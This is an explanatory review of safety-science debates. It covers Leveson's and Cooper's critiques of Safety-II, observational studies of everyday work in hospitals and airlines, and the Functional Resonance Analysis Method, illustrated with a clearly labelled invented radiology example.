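Leveson's other major objection is to the phrase "goes right", because more things can go right while safety gets worse. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and poison its surroundings on the same day, and a factory can raise its output while giving its workers repetitive strain injuries. Like the critics Haavik mentions, Leveson argues that anyone who specifies which outcomes count must again define what must not happen, which for her means hazards and losses.

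Leveson also thinks that people learn the wrong things from success. Someone who skips a step without causing harm concludes that skipping it is safe. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before it gave one of them a massive overdose. It had a design flaw, and its operators had changed how they worked over time. Leveson draws on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's idea that people looking for efficiency drift towards the limits of safe behaviour. They usually discover the limit only by crossing it, and often not even then.

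This objection applies to an organisation that takes success as proof of safety, but not to one that studies successful work to find out how close it came to failing. Such study is needed because people who have skipped a step without harm will keep skipping it until somebody looks. Leveson's own case of the missing drug shows how it helps. The investigators could not have explained the nurse's omission without learning that she routinely omitted the drug and that this had been harmless. Both facts are about work that went right, and nobody responsible for the new operation had noticed that they mattered.

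Her valve example has a similar gap. She argues that if leaving a valve open after maintenance is dangerous, operators must always close it or engineers must redesign the system, and nobody needs to study how all the maintenance is done. She is right that one can identify this hazard from the design. But if operators keep leaving the valve open, someone has to find out why, and the reason may lie in a job unrelated to the valve.

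Leveson's version of safety engineering also takes account of ordinary operation. Engineers use audits and extensive data from daily operations to check whether their design assumptions still hold. She is less fair to Safety-II when she says that its literature mentions no way of anticipating events. Hollnagel proposed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) partly for this purpose. FRAM models how the variability of linked functions combines, and Leveson's 2020 paper criticises it at length.

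### Cooper's conceptual charges

Cooper criticizes Safety-II together with Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, calling them all "New-View". He notes, however, that Hollnagel does not regard Safety-II as part of any New View. Some of Cooper's sharpest criticism is of Dekker's call for "safety anarchists" and has little bearing on Safety-II.

Cooper's most philosophical objection is about epiphenomena, by-products that have no effect on the process that produces them. Hollnagel had called safety an epiphenomenon because people observe only the absence of harm, and he proposed concentrating on working safely. Cooper replies that resilience is also something a system does rather than something it has, so the same criticism applies to it. He is right that Hollnagel cannot use this argument to prefer "resilience" to "safety". But the activities that people call resilient,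 such as noticing that a patient is getting worse and calling for help, do have effects. Whether an organisation can improve them, and whether fewer people then get hurt, does not depend on whether resilience is an epiphenomenon.

The charge that the definitions keep changing is easier to support. Cooper notes that David Woods sorted the uses of "resilience" into four groups in 2015: rebounding from trauma, robustness, stretching rather than breaking when surprised, and keeping the ability to adapt over time. In 2020 Hollnagel announced a further idea, "synesis", which merges safety, quality and production. Cooper concedes that Hollnagel's definitions all emphasise the ability to adapt, so they are not contradictory. The differences still matter in practice, because a hospital could recover quickly from a crisis and still be bad at preventing the next one, and supporters could call it resilient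 or not as it suited them.

Cooper also says the methods are old. He lists briefings before a job, two-minute pauses to look for risks, observation by colleagues and debriefings afterwards, all of which he considers standard practice. He says analysts have compared planned work with actual work since the 1960s. In his abstract he says the New View entirely lacks new practical methods, but in his conclusion he makes an exception for FRAM.

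An old method can still work, so the lack of novelty is mainly a problem for people who promote Safety-II as revolutionary. More usefully, Cooper argues that if a company adopts Safety-II along with briefings and debriefings it could have introduced anyway, and injuries fall, nobody can tell whether the ideas or the briefings were responsible. In a fair trial, the comparison group would have to get the same briefings.

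Provan and colleagues partly answer Cooper by setting out what safety professionals could do differently under Safety-II. They say that nobody had attempted this before in the literature on resilience engineering or related fields, which supports his complaint about the earlier work.

Cooper's account of the philosophy is the weakest part of his paper. He relies on another researcher's statement that resilience engineering means operating as close as possible to the boundaries of failure. He concludes that organisations must keep failing and adding new controls, which would bring back the bureaucracy that proponents of the New View dislike. His example is fishing skippers who keep working as the weather worsens. However, a crew that followed Hollnagel's advice to watch for variability getting out of control would presumably return to port.

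### The missing injury figures

Cooper also makes an empirical objection that doesn't depend on how the terms are defined. He writes that no peer-reviewed study shows that New-View ideas reduce injuries. He cites one review of 472 contributions on resilience engineering, none of which reported an effect on safety performance, and another of 46 works on safety management that found no quantitative studies of whether the approach was useful. The studies that bear on this objection, including later ones, need separate treatment, but the lack of evidence in those reviews was a serious criticism of an idea that had circulated for years and that companies and regulators were already adopting.

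Cooper goes further than his evidence when he says that field research on what goes right failed to improve workplace safety. He cites "positive performance indicators", which Australian construction firms had used since 1994 to track what they did to manage safety. Researchers rarely found reliable links between these indicators and injuries, which is a good reason to doubt the indicators. But the indicators predate Safety-II by well over a decade and do not test it.

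He also calculates that 125,000 American workers might die in a year if only 99.9 per cent stayed unharmed, compared with the 5,333 who died in 2019. This shows that 99.9 per cent is a poor target, but Hollnagel does not propose it as one.

The demand for evidence applies to the older methods as well. Cooper lists ten bodies of research behind them and admits that some of that research leaves much to be desired. Provan and colleagues report no compelling empirical evidence that safety professionals improve the safety of the organisations they work for. Leveson calls the first uses of Safety-III in health care very promising, but several of the works she cites are theses or workshop presentations. Her stronger evidence comes from aviation and submarines, where engineers control far more of the system than anyone does in a hospital.

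### When to control and when to give leeway

Provan and colleagues try to define where each approach applies. They describe Safety-I as "centralized control", in which the organisation decides what is safe, analyses hazards, sets controls, monitors whether people conform and promotes a common safety culture. This approach assumes that the plan for the work is substantially complete. They trace it to Frederick Taylor's doctrine, from the early 1900s, that there is one best way to do every task, and say that companies such as DuPont adapted this doctrine for safety.

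Provan and colleagues describe Safety-II as "guided adaptability", in which the organisation expects surprises and helps people adapt to them, for instance by guiding them on when to give up some output for the sake of safety. "Guided" means that management still has a job to do. They also ask, as a manager would, when to insist on the plan and when to support people who depart from it.

Their definitions suggest insisting on the plan where it is nearly complete, but a manager may not discover that a plan is incomplete until something happens that it does not cover. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave an older answer. In Haavik's summary, he held that systems in which trouble spreads quickly need central control, while systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways need decentralised control. A system with both features would need both kinds of control, which it cannot have, so Perrow thought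 it could not stay safe in the long run. Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that these organisations set the premises for decisions centrally and let people on the spot make the decisions.

Cooper suggests matching the approach to the place, with tight rules around poisonous gas at a plant and looser ones in its corporate offices. This is sensible enough, but it confines Safety-II to the offices, where hardly anyone needs it, even though people who work near the gas also face situations that nobody planned for.

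Leveson's three requirements for resilience provide a more usable rule, although she does not present them as one. A manager could ask whether the person doing the job would notice the danger, have time to respond, and have some way to recover. A nurse who connects the wrong tube may notice only when the patient reacts, so the hospital should buy connectors that do not fit the wrong tube. A nurse who changes the order of her rounds because one patient looks worse can see the effect and change the order back, so she should be free to make that decision. The severity of the possible harm matters too. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, argues that the literature on all three approaches says too little about risk, and that risk analysis could help people decide which approach is suitable. Leveson would probably resist putting probabilities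 on the answer, since she thinks most factors in accidents cannot be expressed in numbers.

### What remains in dispute

The rule works only for dangers that somebody has already identified, which is where Leveson and Hollnagel differ. Leveson thinks analysts with good methods can find most of the important hazards in advance, and can design for some surprises by giving people information and a way to intervene. They can then check the design by observing daily work. Hollnagel thinks that in places like hospitals, too much of the danger comes from combinations of ordinary adjustments that no designer wrote down, so observation has to come much earlier.

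They also disagree about where to spend money. Leveson's objection is strongest if Safety-II takes staff and attention away from hazard analysis, and much weaker if an organisation does both, as Hollnagel and colleagues recommend. To compare the two approaches, one team could analyse a hospital ward's hazards from its design while another observed its ordinary work, and each could list what it expected to go wrong. The ward's incidents over the next few years would show which team had missed more.

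## Observing everyday work: work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Learning from ordinary work requires finding out how people do it, and written procedures are often a poor guide. Safety-II researchers use "work-as-imagined" for a job as designers, managers and procedures describe or assume it, and "work-as-done" for the job as people carry it out under real conditions. The distinction is older than Safety-II. French-speaking ergonomists were already separating the prescribed task from the worker's real activity in the 1950s.

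Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is often the reason things go right. They contrast this with the Safety-I view, which they describe as holding that things go right because people work as imagined, so a gap is a warning.

Some gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is unavoidable. A hospital plans its staffing, equipment, training and protocols for the demand it expects, based mostly on past experience. If a nurse calls in sick or ten extra patients arrive, nobody can rewrite the protocol in time. Janet Anderson, Alastair Ross and their colleagues built the CARE model (Concepts for Applying Resilience Engineering) around this problem and described it in 2016 in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*. In the model, work-as-imagined is an intended match between demand and capacity.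 A "misalignment" occurs when demand exceeds capacity, and an "adaptation" is whatever staff do in response.

Staff also depart from the plan when nothing forces them to. Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model* that people whose work is fairly stable find ways to make it quicker and easier, which also widens the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done.

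The size of the gap varies widely. In a doctoral thesis, Iflaifel compared the imagined and actual steps for giving hospital patients insulin through a variable-rate drip, and found that they mostly matched. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published arrival route, even with an allowance of 300 feet in height and a mile to either side. The flight tracks do not show why the others deviated. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, and controllers may have rerouted others. The figure is therefore not evidence that the other 87.6 per cent were either skilful or dangerous.

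### On the wards of London hospitals

Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond 'find and fix'*, used the CARE model in a large London teaching hospital. They observed the emergency department for 104 hours and the older people's unit for 60, and held 29 interviews. They then wrote an account of how staff did each main activity and searched it for misalignments, adaptations and trade-offs.

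In the older people's unit, sending patients home was the hard part. A discharge might depend on treatment, social services, equipment, transport and the family, and different professionals kept the information in different places. Staff reread notes and questioned colleagues to find out what still needed doing, and sometimes repeated work because nobody had recorded it. In the emergency department, a senior nurse walked round counting patients, checking on test results and asking doctors about their cases. By the time individual clinicians noticed that the department was under pressure, it was often too late to prevent delays.

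Anderson and colleagues decided against a new discharge protocol, because no protocol could cover all the variation they had seen. They proposed a shared display of each patient's progress towards discharge and a live display of the emergency department's load. Despite their title, this is finding a problem and proposing a fix, though nobody had to be harmed first. They write that traditional quality improvement had not addressed these problems, which seems plausible, but they did not test whether the displays would help.

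Sanford and colleagues counted misalignments and adaptations on five wards of a large teaching hospital in central London, where two social scientists spent 88.5 hours between October 2018 and March 2019. The researchers found 365 misalignments in the field notes, about four an hour, and sorted them into six types.

| Misalignment | Example from the wards |
|---|---|
| Equipment | There are not enough computers |
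| Staffing | Someone calls in sick |
| Communication | Nobody tells the medical team that its consultant has moved to another team |
| Space | A team holds its meeting in a corridor |
| Process | A patient is well enough to leave but unsafe alone at home, and does not qualify for more care |
| Workflow | A colleague interrupts a nurse who is caring for a patient |

The researchers could link 212 of the misalignments to an adaptation. In the other 153 cases, staff either did not adapt or did so where the observers could not see it. Staff most often adapted by changing who did a task, when, or (most commonly) how. They also moved people or equipment, and they took on work outside their own jobs, as when a ward manager delivered meal trays. Taking on such work was the usual response to a staff shortage.

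Staff often asked for more people or equipment first and improvised when they did not get them. One nurse could not find anyone to relieve her for lunch. The nurse in charge suggested that she leave a health care assistant on the ward and eat in the discharge lounge next door, where the assistant could fetch her.

An adaptation can also cause problems later. Doctors on one ward wrote discharge summaries early to save time later, but plans changed afterwards. An observer saw a patient notice that the summary gave the wrong date for an outpatient test. A nurse went through the correct plan with the patient, but nobody corrected the summary, which also went to the patient's family doctor. The researchers could not tell whether the family doctor got the right date.

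A second researcher coded a quarter of the transcripts. After the two researchers discussed their disagreements and amended the coding, they agreed on about 93 per cent of the misalignments and 95 per cent of the adaptations. So people can learn to recognise adaptations fairly consistently, at least after discussing them, but the scheme has no category for whether an adaptation was a good idea.

These studies also make work-as-done sound more uniform than it probably is. *Room for resilience*, a study of Dutch hospitals, found that colleagues held different views, worked in different ways and did not discuss quality as a team. A ward may therefore have several versions of work-as-done, and an observer who follows one nurse will learn only one of them.

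### Asking staff about blood transfusion

Another way to learn about everyday work is to ask the people who do it. Steven Shorrock, who co-wrote the 2013 white paper, calls what people say about their work "work-as-disclosed", because they choose what to say and to whom. For *Resilience in the blood transfusion process*, Watt, Jun and Waterson (2019) collected 66 adaptations from 37 hospital employees. They classed 83 per cent as forced, because the ideal solution was not possible, and 17 per cent as proactive, because staff had improved on arrangements that were already adequate.

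*Human Factors in Blood Transfusion* (Watt, 2019), a set of slides, reports that the sample had grown to 59 staff in four hospitals, with 99 adaptations across all nine steps from the request for blood to the transfusion itself. Watt asked each person to describe the biggest or most recent difficulty they had faced in carrying out the procedure, and what they did about it. Given that question, it is not surprising that everyone reported a problem, or that most of the adaptations were forced.

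One nurse who arranged transfusions for outpatients needed a form to be posted before anyone could take the blood sample. The hospital's administrators were supposed to post it, but that caused delays, so in urgent cases she bought her own stamps. This got the patient's blood tested sooner, but it also hid the delays from anyone who might fix them. Watt and colleagues found that staff generally changed how they did a task without addressing the cause of the problem.

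In Watt's rather different example of a preferred adaptation, staff on a day ward brought in programmable pumps to stop patients from turning up the flow of their own transfusions. Patients did this to finish sooner, but it can overload the circulation and kill them. The staff's response is good everyday problem-solving. It is also what Leveson would recommend, since the pump is a designed constraint that removes a dangerous kind of variability.

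Managers or colleagues were largely unaware of 79 per cent of the adaptations in the published study. In the larger sample, Watt asked how supportive the manager or department had been. The answer was "not applicable" for 73 of the 99 adaptations, which Watt took as a sign that staff had often acted without approval. This measure is indirect, because a manager may have known about the stamps and said nothing. But even if the true figure is much lower, managers could not judge many of the practices their departments relied on.

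### Watching normal flights

Airlines have done this kind of observation for longer than hospitals and on a larger scale. Their Line Operations Safety Audits of ordinary flights began in 1994, when managers at Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using what they had learned in a new course on how crews work together. The managers couldn't find this out from simulator sessions or examinations, because pilots knew how to perform well in both. Delta and the University of Texas collected over 450 observations within three months.

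The developers worried most that pilots would change their behaviour for the observers. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes the safeguards against this. Crews can refuse an observer, who then takes another flight. Observers, most of whom are pilots at the same airline, record no names, dates or flight numbers. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the data for discipline. After more than 2,200 audited flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over an observation. According to the FAA's *General Questions* about the audits, frontline staff may change their behaviour at first but soon return to normal if their peers do the observing.

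The results suggest that crews do not hide much from observers. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in a first audit at IranAir, observers recorded at least one crew error on 94 per cent of 132 flights, and as many as 20 on a single flight. Crews could still avoid deliberate shortcuts while being observed, because shortcuts are easier to stop than mistakes. Those shortcuts also matter more for Safety-II.

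Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, trained all its pilots in managing errors, and ran another audit in 2000. A manager there reported a 70 per cent drop in approaches that were unstable by the airline's criteria. This is encouraging, although pilots who had just learned what the auditors valued might also have behaved differently while being observed.

NASA's researchers think the audits miss much of what pilots do well. Observers have detailed codes for threats and errors but record good performance only in free text. Holbrook and colleagues point out that pilots often act before any threat appears, for example by planning for another runway, and the codes don't systematically capture this. British and Irish air traffic services have tried a survey of positive habits, such as how controllers scan and listen, but it covers only five areas.

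American Airlines went further, setting up a Learning and Improvement Team in 2018 to record resilient behaviour in the cockpit. The airline's *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes the team's first 100 observed flights. The team had 1,556 entries to review, about 16 per flight, each recording one useful thing a pilot did. About half concerned coordination, such as telling the other pilot something new. The reviewers removed 110 entries because they showed only that crews had complied with standard procedures. Removing them suits a team looking for what procedures leave out, but a crew who ran every checklist perfectly would contribute little to the airline's record of what goes well.

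The team also tested whether its four observers labelled behaviour the same way, using two written reports of flights. All four chose the same specific behaviour in 27 per cent of cases, and at least three did in 42 per cent. For the four broad categories, at least three agreed 87 per cent of the time. The airline found this surprisingly good for a team with two newcomers, and the two experienced observers agreed on nearly everything. But the test did not show whether observers in a cockpit would notice the same events, because somebody else had already noticed and written down the events they labelled.

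What observers notice depends on their training. The two senior observers had come from the error audits and needed about six months to change their "lens". A colleague from the audits thought that nobody could do both kinds of observation on the same flight. If so, an auditor could return from a flight with a list of errors while a member of American's team returned from the same flight with a list of good decisions, and neither list alone would be enough to judge how safe the flight was. Southwest Airlines has a similar programme. An opinion article in Aviation Week reports that the directors of such programmes say they have seen results, although they are not neutral judges of their own programmes.

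### How often pilots intervene

In 2016 Uber, which was planning an air taxi service, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as soon as possible. NASA's Jon Holbrook objected that this counts the accidents people contribute to and ignores the ones they prevent. In Holbrook (2019), *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, he offered a rough calculation, which he called a thought experiment:

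1. Jets worldwide made about 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents.
2. Human error is implicated in up to 80 per cent of accidents, which gives 310.
3. Pilots intervene to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, which gives about 48.8 million flights.

Dividing the third figure by the second gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union with an interest in keeping pilots in cockpits, published that ratio in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) and described each intervention as having kept a flight safe.

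Holbrook took the 20 per cent figure from an American working group on cockpit automation, and the calculation applies it to every airline in the world for ten years. The calculation leaves out whatever pilots do about weather, traffic and other people's mistakes, so in that respect it is too low. ALPA's wording also makes the much bigger assumption that every intervention prevented an accident, which would mean that one flight in five would otherwise have crashed. Many of the malfunctions must have been minor faults that would not have caused a crash.

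The comparison is also lopsided because it counts interventions however trivial the fault, but counts errors only when they contributed to an accident. If observers counted every error, as they did at IranAir, they might well find that more flights have errors than malfunctions.

The ratio is more useful as a threshold. Pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have become an accident without them. If the rate were one in 10,000, they prevented about 4,900 accidents, compared with the 310 that human error contributed to. If it were one in a million, they prevented about 49. The calculation doesn't establish the true rate, but one in 157,000 is a low threshold, and the true rate is probably higher. Even then, the decision Uber had in mind depends on how many of those malfunctions an automated system would have handled.

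### Whether an adaptation is safe

Observers can see how people do a job, what gets in their way and which adaptations recur, but they are much less able to tell whether an adaptation is safe. Even if none of the 212 adaptations on the London wards had led to serious harm, the usual statistical rule would exclude only a rate of harm above about 1.4 per cent, and the 212 were a mixture of very different practices. Watt puts the risk of a preventable death in British transfusion at 1 in 167,000 components transfused, so a shortcut could double that risk without any observer noticing.

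Even the visible results are hard to judge. When a London ward ran out of computers, a doctor wrote her notes on paper and the ward round continued. Sanford and colleagues call this a successful adaptation, but the doctor had to type up the notes later, other staff got the information late, and the team couldn't check the patient's observations during the review. Sanford and colleagues accept that researchers still need to work out what counts as success, and for whom.

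Judging an adaptation successful because nothing bad followed relies on hindsight, as does the blame that resilience engineering began by criticising. Holbrook and colleagues found that existing lists of good behaviour by pilots and controllers also mix up good actions with good results. They look for behaviour that is desirable whatever happens next, such as anticipating when a procedure will not work. This avoids hindsight but is very general. For example, agreeing that a nurse should think ahead does not settle whether she should eat her lunch next door.

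Worse, a group may have grown used to something dangerous. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but as the shuttles kept returning safely, they came to treat the damage as acceptable. *Acting between guidelines and reality* (Hedsköld, Andreen Sachs and colleagues, 2021) describes the same process in health care, where conflicting goals can lead staff to accept unsafe behaviour and breaches of safety protocols.

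An observer would have trouble telling this from resilience, because in both cases people depart from the procedure, the work gets done and nobody objects. Hedsköld and colleagues interviewed eight Swedish intensive care managers, one of whom called too heavy a workload devastating for safety because staff start to prioritise and ignore basic safety routines. Using Sanford's scheme, an observer could record the same behaviour as a process adaptation to a staffing misalignment.

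Supporters of observation can fairly reply that managers cannot stop bad adaptations they do not know about. Some of the Swedish managers dealt with this by working on the ward themselves, one of them for two weeks in every four, and they said they had to balance following standard procedures with questioning them. Iflaifel suggests checking whether an adaptation is temporary or has become permanent, since one that works for an afternoon may not work as a routine. Watt expects forced adaptations to be less resilient than preferred ones. Both are reasonable ways to choose which adaptations to examine more closely, but neither measures risk.

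Measuring it, as with the shortcut in a million operations, means comparing work that ended well with work that did not. Holbrook and colleagues open their report with the wartime statistician Abraham Wald, who realised that bombers needed armour where the returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit there had not returned. They use the story to argue for studying success, but the returning bombers were the successes, and the analysts went wrong because they had only those bombers to examine.

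NASA's own analysis of recorded flight data comes closer to what is needed. The researchers took 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to identify states that tended to precede the excess speed. They then looked at what the pilots had done on flights that had been in such a state but were not too fast at 1,000 feet. In one the crew had reset the target speed, and in another they had slowed the descent. The aircraft makes these recordings whether or not anyone is watching, which largely avoids the observer effect. The recordings do not include the pilots' reasons, so somebody still has to ask them. Hospitals have nothing comparable for most of what happens on a ward. An observer there can suggest which adaptations to investigate but will rarely see enough of them fail.

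## Modelling how ordinary variability combines

Observers usually record adaptations one at a time. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of studying how they combine. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, dates the method to 2004, when it was called the Functional Resonance Accident Model. The name changed after its users decided it suited any kind of work, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

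### Building a model

An analyst starts by listing functions, the activities that the work requires. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018), a guide for people learning FRAM, uses the example of making cup noodles. One function is to wait until the noodles are tender. The wait starts when boiling water covers the noodles and should last two to three minutes. The cook has to learn the waiting time from somewhere, so the analyst adds another function, reading the instructions on the lid. Analysts find missing activities by looking for things a function needs that no listed function provides.

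Hollnagel describes each function by up to six aspects. The table applies them to a radiologist in an invented hospital.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: to read a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The next scan on the reading list |
| Output | What the function produces | A report |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can start | All the images have arrived |
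| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | The clinical details on the request form |
| Control | What guides the function | The department's reporting guideline |
| Time | When the function must happen, or how long it may take | Urgent scans within an hour |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other. For example, a ward doctor requesting a scan provides clinical details, which the radiologist uses to read the scan. To keep the model from growing forever, the analyst can treat some functions, such as planning the evening's staffing, as constant while the work goes on. Hollnagel calls these background functions, and the analyst doesn't need to explain them further. Foreground functions are those whose variation could affect the result.

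The analyst then describes how each output varies. In the simpler of Hollnagel's two schemes, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A precise output meets the needs of the person who uses it next, and an acceptable one requires some adjustment. An imprecise one has to be interpreted or checked first, which takes time that the person needed for something else.

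Finally, the analyst follows the couplings to find where variation in one function would increase variation in the next and where it would die out. The analyst then recommends ways to monitor variation, damp it, or encourage it where it helps.

### A constructed example: the late head scan

Suppose that a patient who takes blood thinners has a headache after a fall. The patient has a small bleed inside the skull and needs treatment within four hours of the scan. The case and all its numbers are invented. The model has five functions:

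1. To request a scan. A ward doctor fills in a form, which goes to both the software and the radiologist.
2. To order the reading list. Software ranks the waiting scans by urgency, using the forms and the images.
3. To read the scan. A radiologist works down the list, writes reports and telephones the ward about anything that looks dangerous.
4. To act on the report. Ward staff act within 10 minutes of a call. If nobody calls, they find the report when they next check the system.
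5. To staff the evening. This is a background function, which supplies one radiologist.

On an ordinary evening, the form includes the fall and the blood thinners. The software puts the scan third on the list, and the radiologist, who takes 8 minutes per scan, sees the bleed and telephones. The ward starts treatment within 34 minutes of the scan.

On a busy evening, the doctor hurriedly writes only that the patient has a headache, so the software puts the scan fourteenth in the queue. The radiologist sees a faint bright patch, which would be alarming in someone on blood thinners but might otherwise mean nothing. The radiologist mentions a possible small bleed in the written report but doesn't telephone. Interruptions have also slowed the reading to 12 minutes per scan, and the ward is checking for reports every two hours instead of every hour.

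| What varies | Minutes until the radiologist has read the scan | Longest wait until the ward acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 8 = 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Slow reading only | 3 × 12 = 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Infrequent ward checks only | 3 × 8 = 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Vague form only | 14 × 8 = 112 | 60 | 172 |
| All three | 14 × 12 = 168 | 120 | 288 |

With any one of these variations alone, the patient is still treated more than an hour before the limit. Together, they can delay treatment until 48 minutes after it, even though every output was usable and nobody did anything unusual for a busy evening.

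Adding up the separate delays gives only 184 minutes, which would still be safe. The other 104 minutes come from how the functions affect one another. Slow reading delays the patient by 12 minutes when the scan is third on the list but by 56 when it is fourteenth. The longer gaps between ward checks do no harm if the radiologist telephones.

The model also helps to compare remedies. If the radiologist returned to 8 minutes per scan, the total would fall to 232 minutes, and if the ward returned to hourly checks, it would fall to 228. Either change would only just save the patient. Requiring the radiologist to telephone about any possible bleed, whatever is written on the form, would cut the total to 178.

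The most effective change is to make doctors answer questions about falls and blood thinners before they can submit the form. If this doctor answered correctly, the total would be 46 minutes. The change works so well because the form affects both the ranking and the decision to telephone. The telephone rule would still help when a doctor ticks the wrong box, so the hospital might want both changes, provided that the extra calls did not slow the reading much further.

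### Where the analogy with resonance stops

Hollnagel uses the term "functional resonance" for the way everyday variations, each too slight to notice, interact to produce one that people can detect. The name comes from physics, where a structure vibrates most strongly at certain frequencies, and small pushes repeated at one of those frequencies can make the vibrations build up until the structure breaks.

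Hollnagel presents this as an analogy, and it is a loose one. A radiology department has no natural frequency, and nothing in the example repeated rhythmically. Engineers can calculate which frequencies endanger a bridge, but there is no equivalent calculation for a hospital, and he acknowledges that there is no generally accepted way to quantify variability. The analogy does hold in that small variations can have a disproportionately large effect, but "interaction" would describe that just as well.

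Each of the 288 minutes has an ordinary cause that an investigator could find the next day, although Hollnagel also calls such outcomes "non-causal".

### The same evening as a fault tree

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back through the failures that could produce it, joining them with "and" or "or". For a bleed treated too late, the obvious branches are that the software crashed, the radiologist missed the bleed or the report went astray. None of these happened. The analyst could add a branch that joins a low ranking, slow reading, no telephone call and infrequent ward checks with "and", but would have to think of that combination first, which FRAM makes more likely. However, unlike a basic FRAM model, a fault tree can give a probability for the event if the analyst knows how likely each failure is.

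Comparisons on real work have had similar results. Patriarca and colleagues describe a maritime safety assessment in which FRAM led participants to organisational hazards they could not find from the fault tree alone. Another maritime comparison found that FRAM took the analyst more effort.

### Adding numbers

Patriarca and colleagues review several attempts to make FRAM quantitative. In an early version, the analyst scores the variability of each output and applies coefficients for couplings that amplify or damp it. Researchers used this version on a German system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. In Monte Carlo versions, a computer repeatedly draws the timing and precision of the outputs at random, and the analyst sees which functions contribute most to the variation. Researchers have used these on runway incursions, railway accidents and neurosurgery. Others have used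 fuzzy logic, which handles vague ratings such as "fairly good", to weigh the conditions people were working under.

Another approach is model checking, in which software searches the possible combinations for any that would violate a safety requirement. This approach comes closest to what the radiology department would want, but it takes so much computing that by 2020 researchers had applied it only to fairly small models.

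All these versions need realistic numbers, including how often variations occur together. Suppose that one form in 10 is vague, that reading is slow on one evening in five, and that ward checks are infrequent on one evening in five. If these are independent, all three coincide for one patient in 250. If reading and ward checks slow down on the same busy evenings, all three coincide for one patient in 50. A simulation that drew each variation separately, or a fault tree built on the assumption of independence, would therefore understate the risk fivefold.

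### Use, cost and agreement between analysts

FRAM has some official standing. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, published guidance on the method in *FRAM* (2024), and Fassam, in *The investigator's toolkit*, says HSSIB uses it among other methods in its patient safety investigations. In their review, Patriarca and colleagues found most applications in aviation, with health care another major field and a few on remote subjects such as deer hunting. The research community was small, with 13 of the 355 authors accounting for 80 of the 193 publications. All six researchers who conducted the review had broad experience with FRAM, and four had relied on it heavily in their doctoral theses.

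Many people who say they use FRAM do only part of it. In *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 68 studies and counted a step as reported if the study covered even one aspect of it. Only 20 studies, or 29 per cent, reported all four of Hollnagel's steps. Twenty-three did not report how the functions varied, and 38 did not report how variations combined, which is the purpose the method is named for. These studies may still have produced useful maps of how people work, but they provide little evidence about whether FRAM can find dangerous combinations.

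Even the studies that covered variability defined it differently, some as variation within a function and others as the effect of that variation on other functions. They used the Time aspect less than any other, although several that left it out concluded that time played a large part in the work they had studied. A FRAM model of the late head scan without any times in it would not have represented the delay.

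Patriarca and colleagues report that several publications also describe the method as resource-intensive, because analysts need access to the workplace and to frontline staff. More than half the publications used at least three sources of data. Analysts have no clear rule for when to stop adding functions, and the diagrams can become overwhelming. Luijcks and colleagues report that diagrams in health care had 23 functions on average, slightly above a proposed limit of 20 that has no evidence behind it.

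*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of drug infusions in a veterinary hospital, calls FRAM demanding, time-consuming and subjective, and says the choice between labels such as "precondition" and "resource" can seem a matter of semantics. Hollnagel writes in his guide that it is not necessarily critical whether an analyst calls something an input or a precondition, as long as the model includes it.

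Disagreement about what to include matters more, because an analyst who left out the form's coupling to the telephone call would recommend different changes. Only one of the 68 health care studies mentioned measuring agreement between coders, though in 18 at least two authors analysed the material independently. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, argue that different analysts, or even the same analyst on two occasions, are unlikely to build the same model of the same work. They conclude that the usual test of reliability, repeating the analysis and comparing the results, seems inappropriate for FRAM, which is odd because they also accept that a method can be valid only if it is reliable. A hospital needs to know whether two teams would give it different warnings before it acts on either.

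### Checking models against what happens

In health care, 59 per cent of the studies reported validating their models with the people concerned, mostly in workshops or meetings. Staff can spot a missing step or a wrong connection this way. They are less likely to know whether the combinations that worry the analysts are the ones that later harm patients.

Grabbe and colleagues ran a stricter test. Their model of overtaking on a country road had 285 functions, and they varied two of them in a driving simulator. In some runs the car ahead braked, accelerated and weaved, and in others the oncoming cars drove at 120 kilometres an hour instead of 100. The researchers compared the effects on 40 drivers with the model's predictions, counting hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. They repeated the test with a truck in front and in fog and rain, and put half the drivers under time pressure.

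The researchers found that their FRAM model had limited predictive validity and would not apply under changed conditions unless they adapted it. They suggest using such tests to calibrate models rather than to validate them. The experiment covered only two functions of one very large model, so it does not show how well FRAM works elsewhere. It also tested only whether a change in one function affects the next, which is much easier to predict than an accident.

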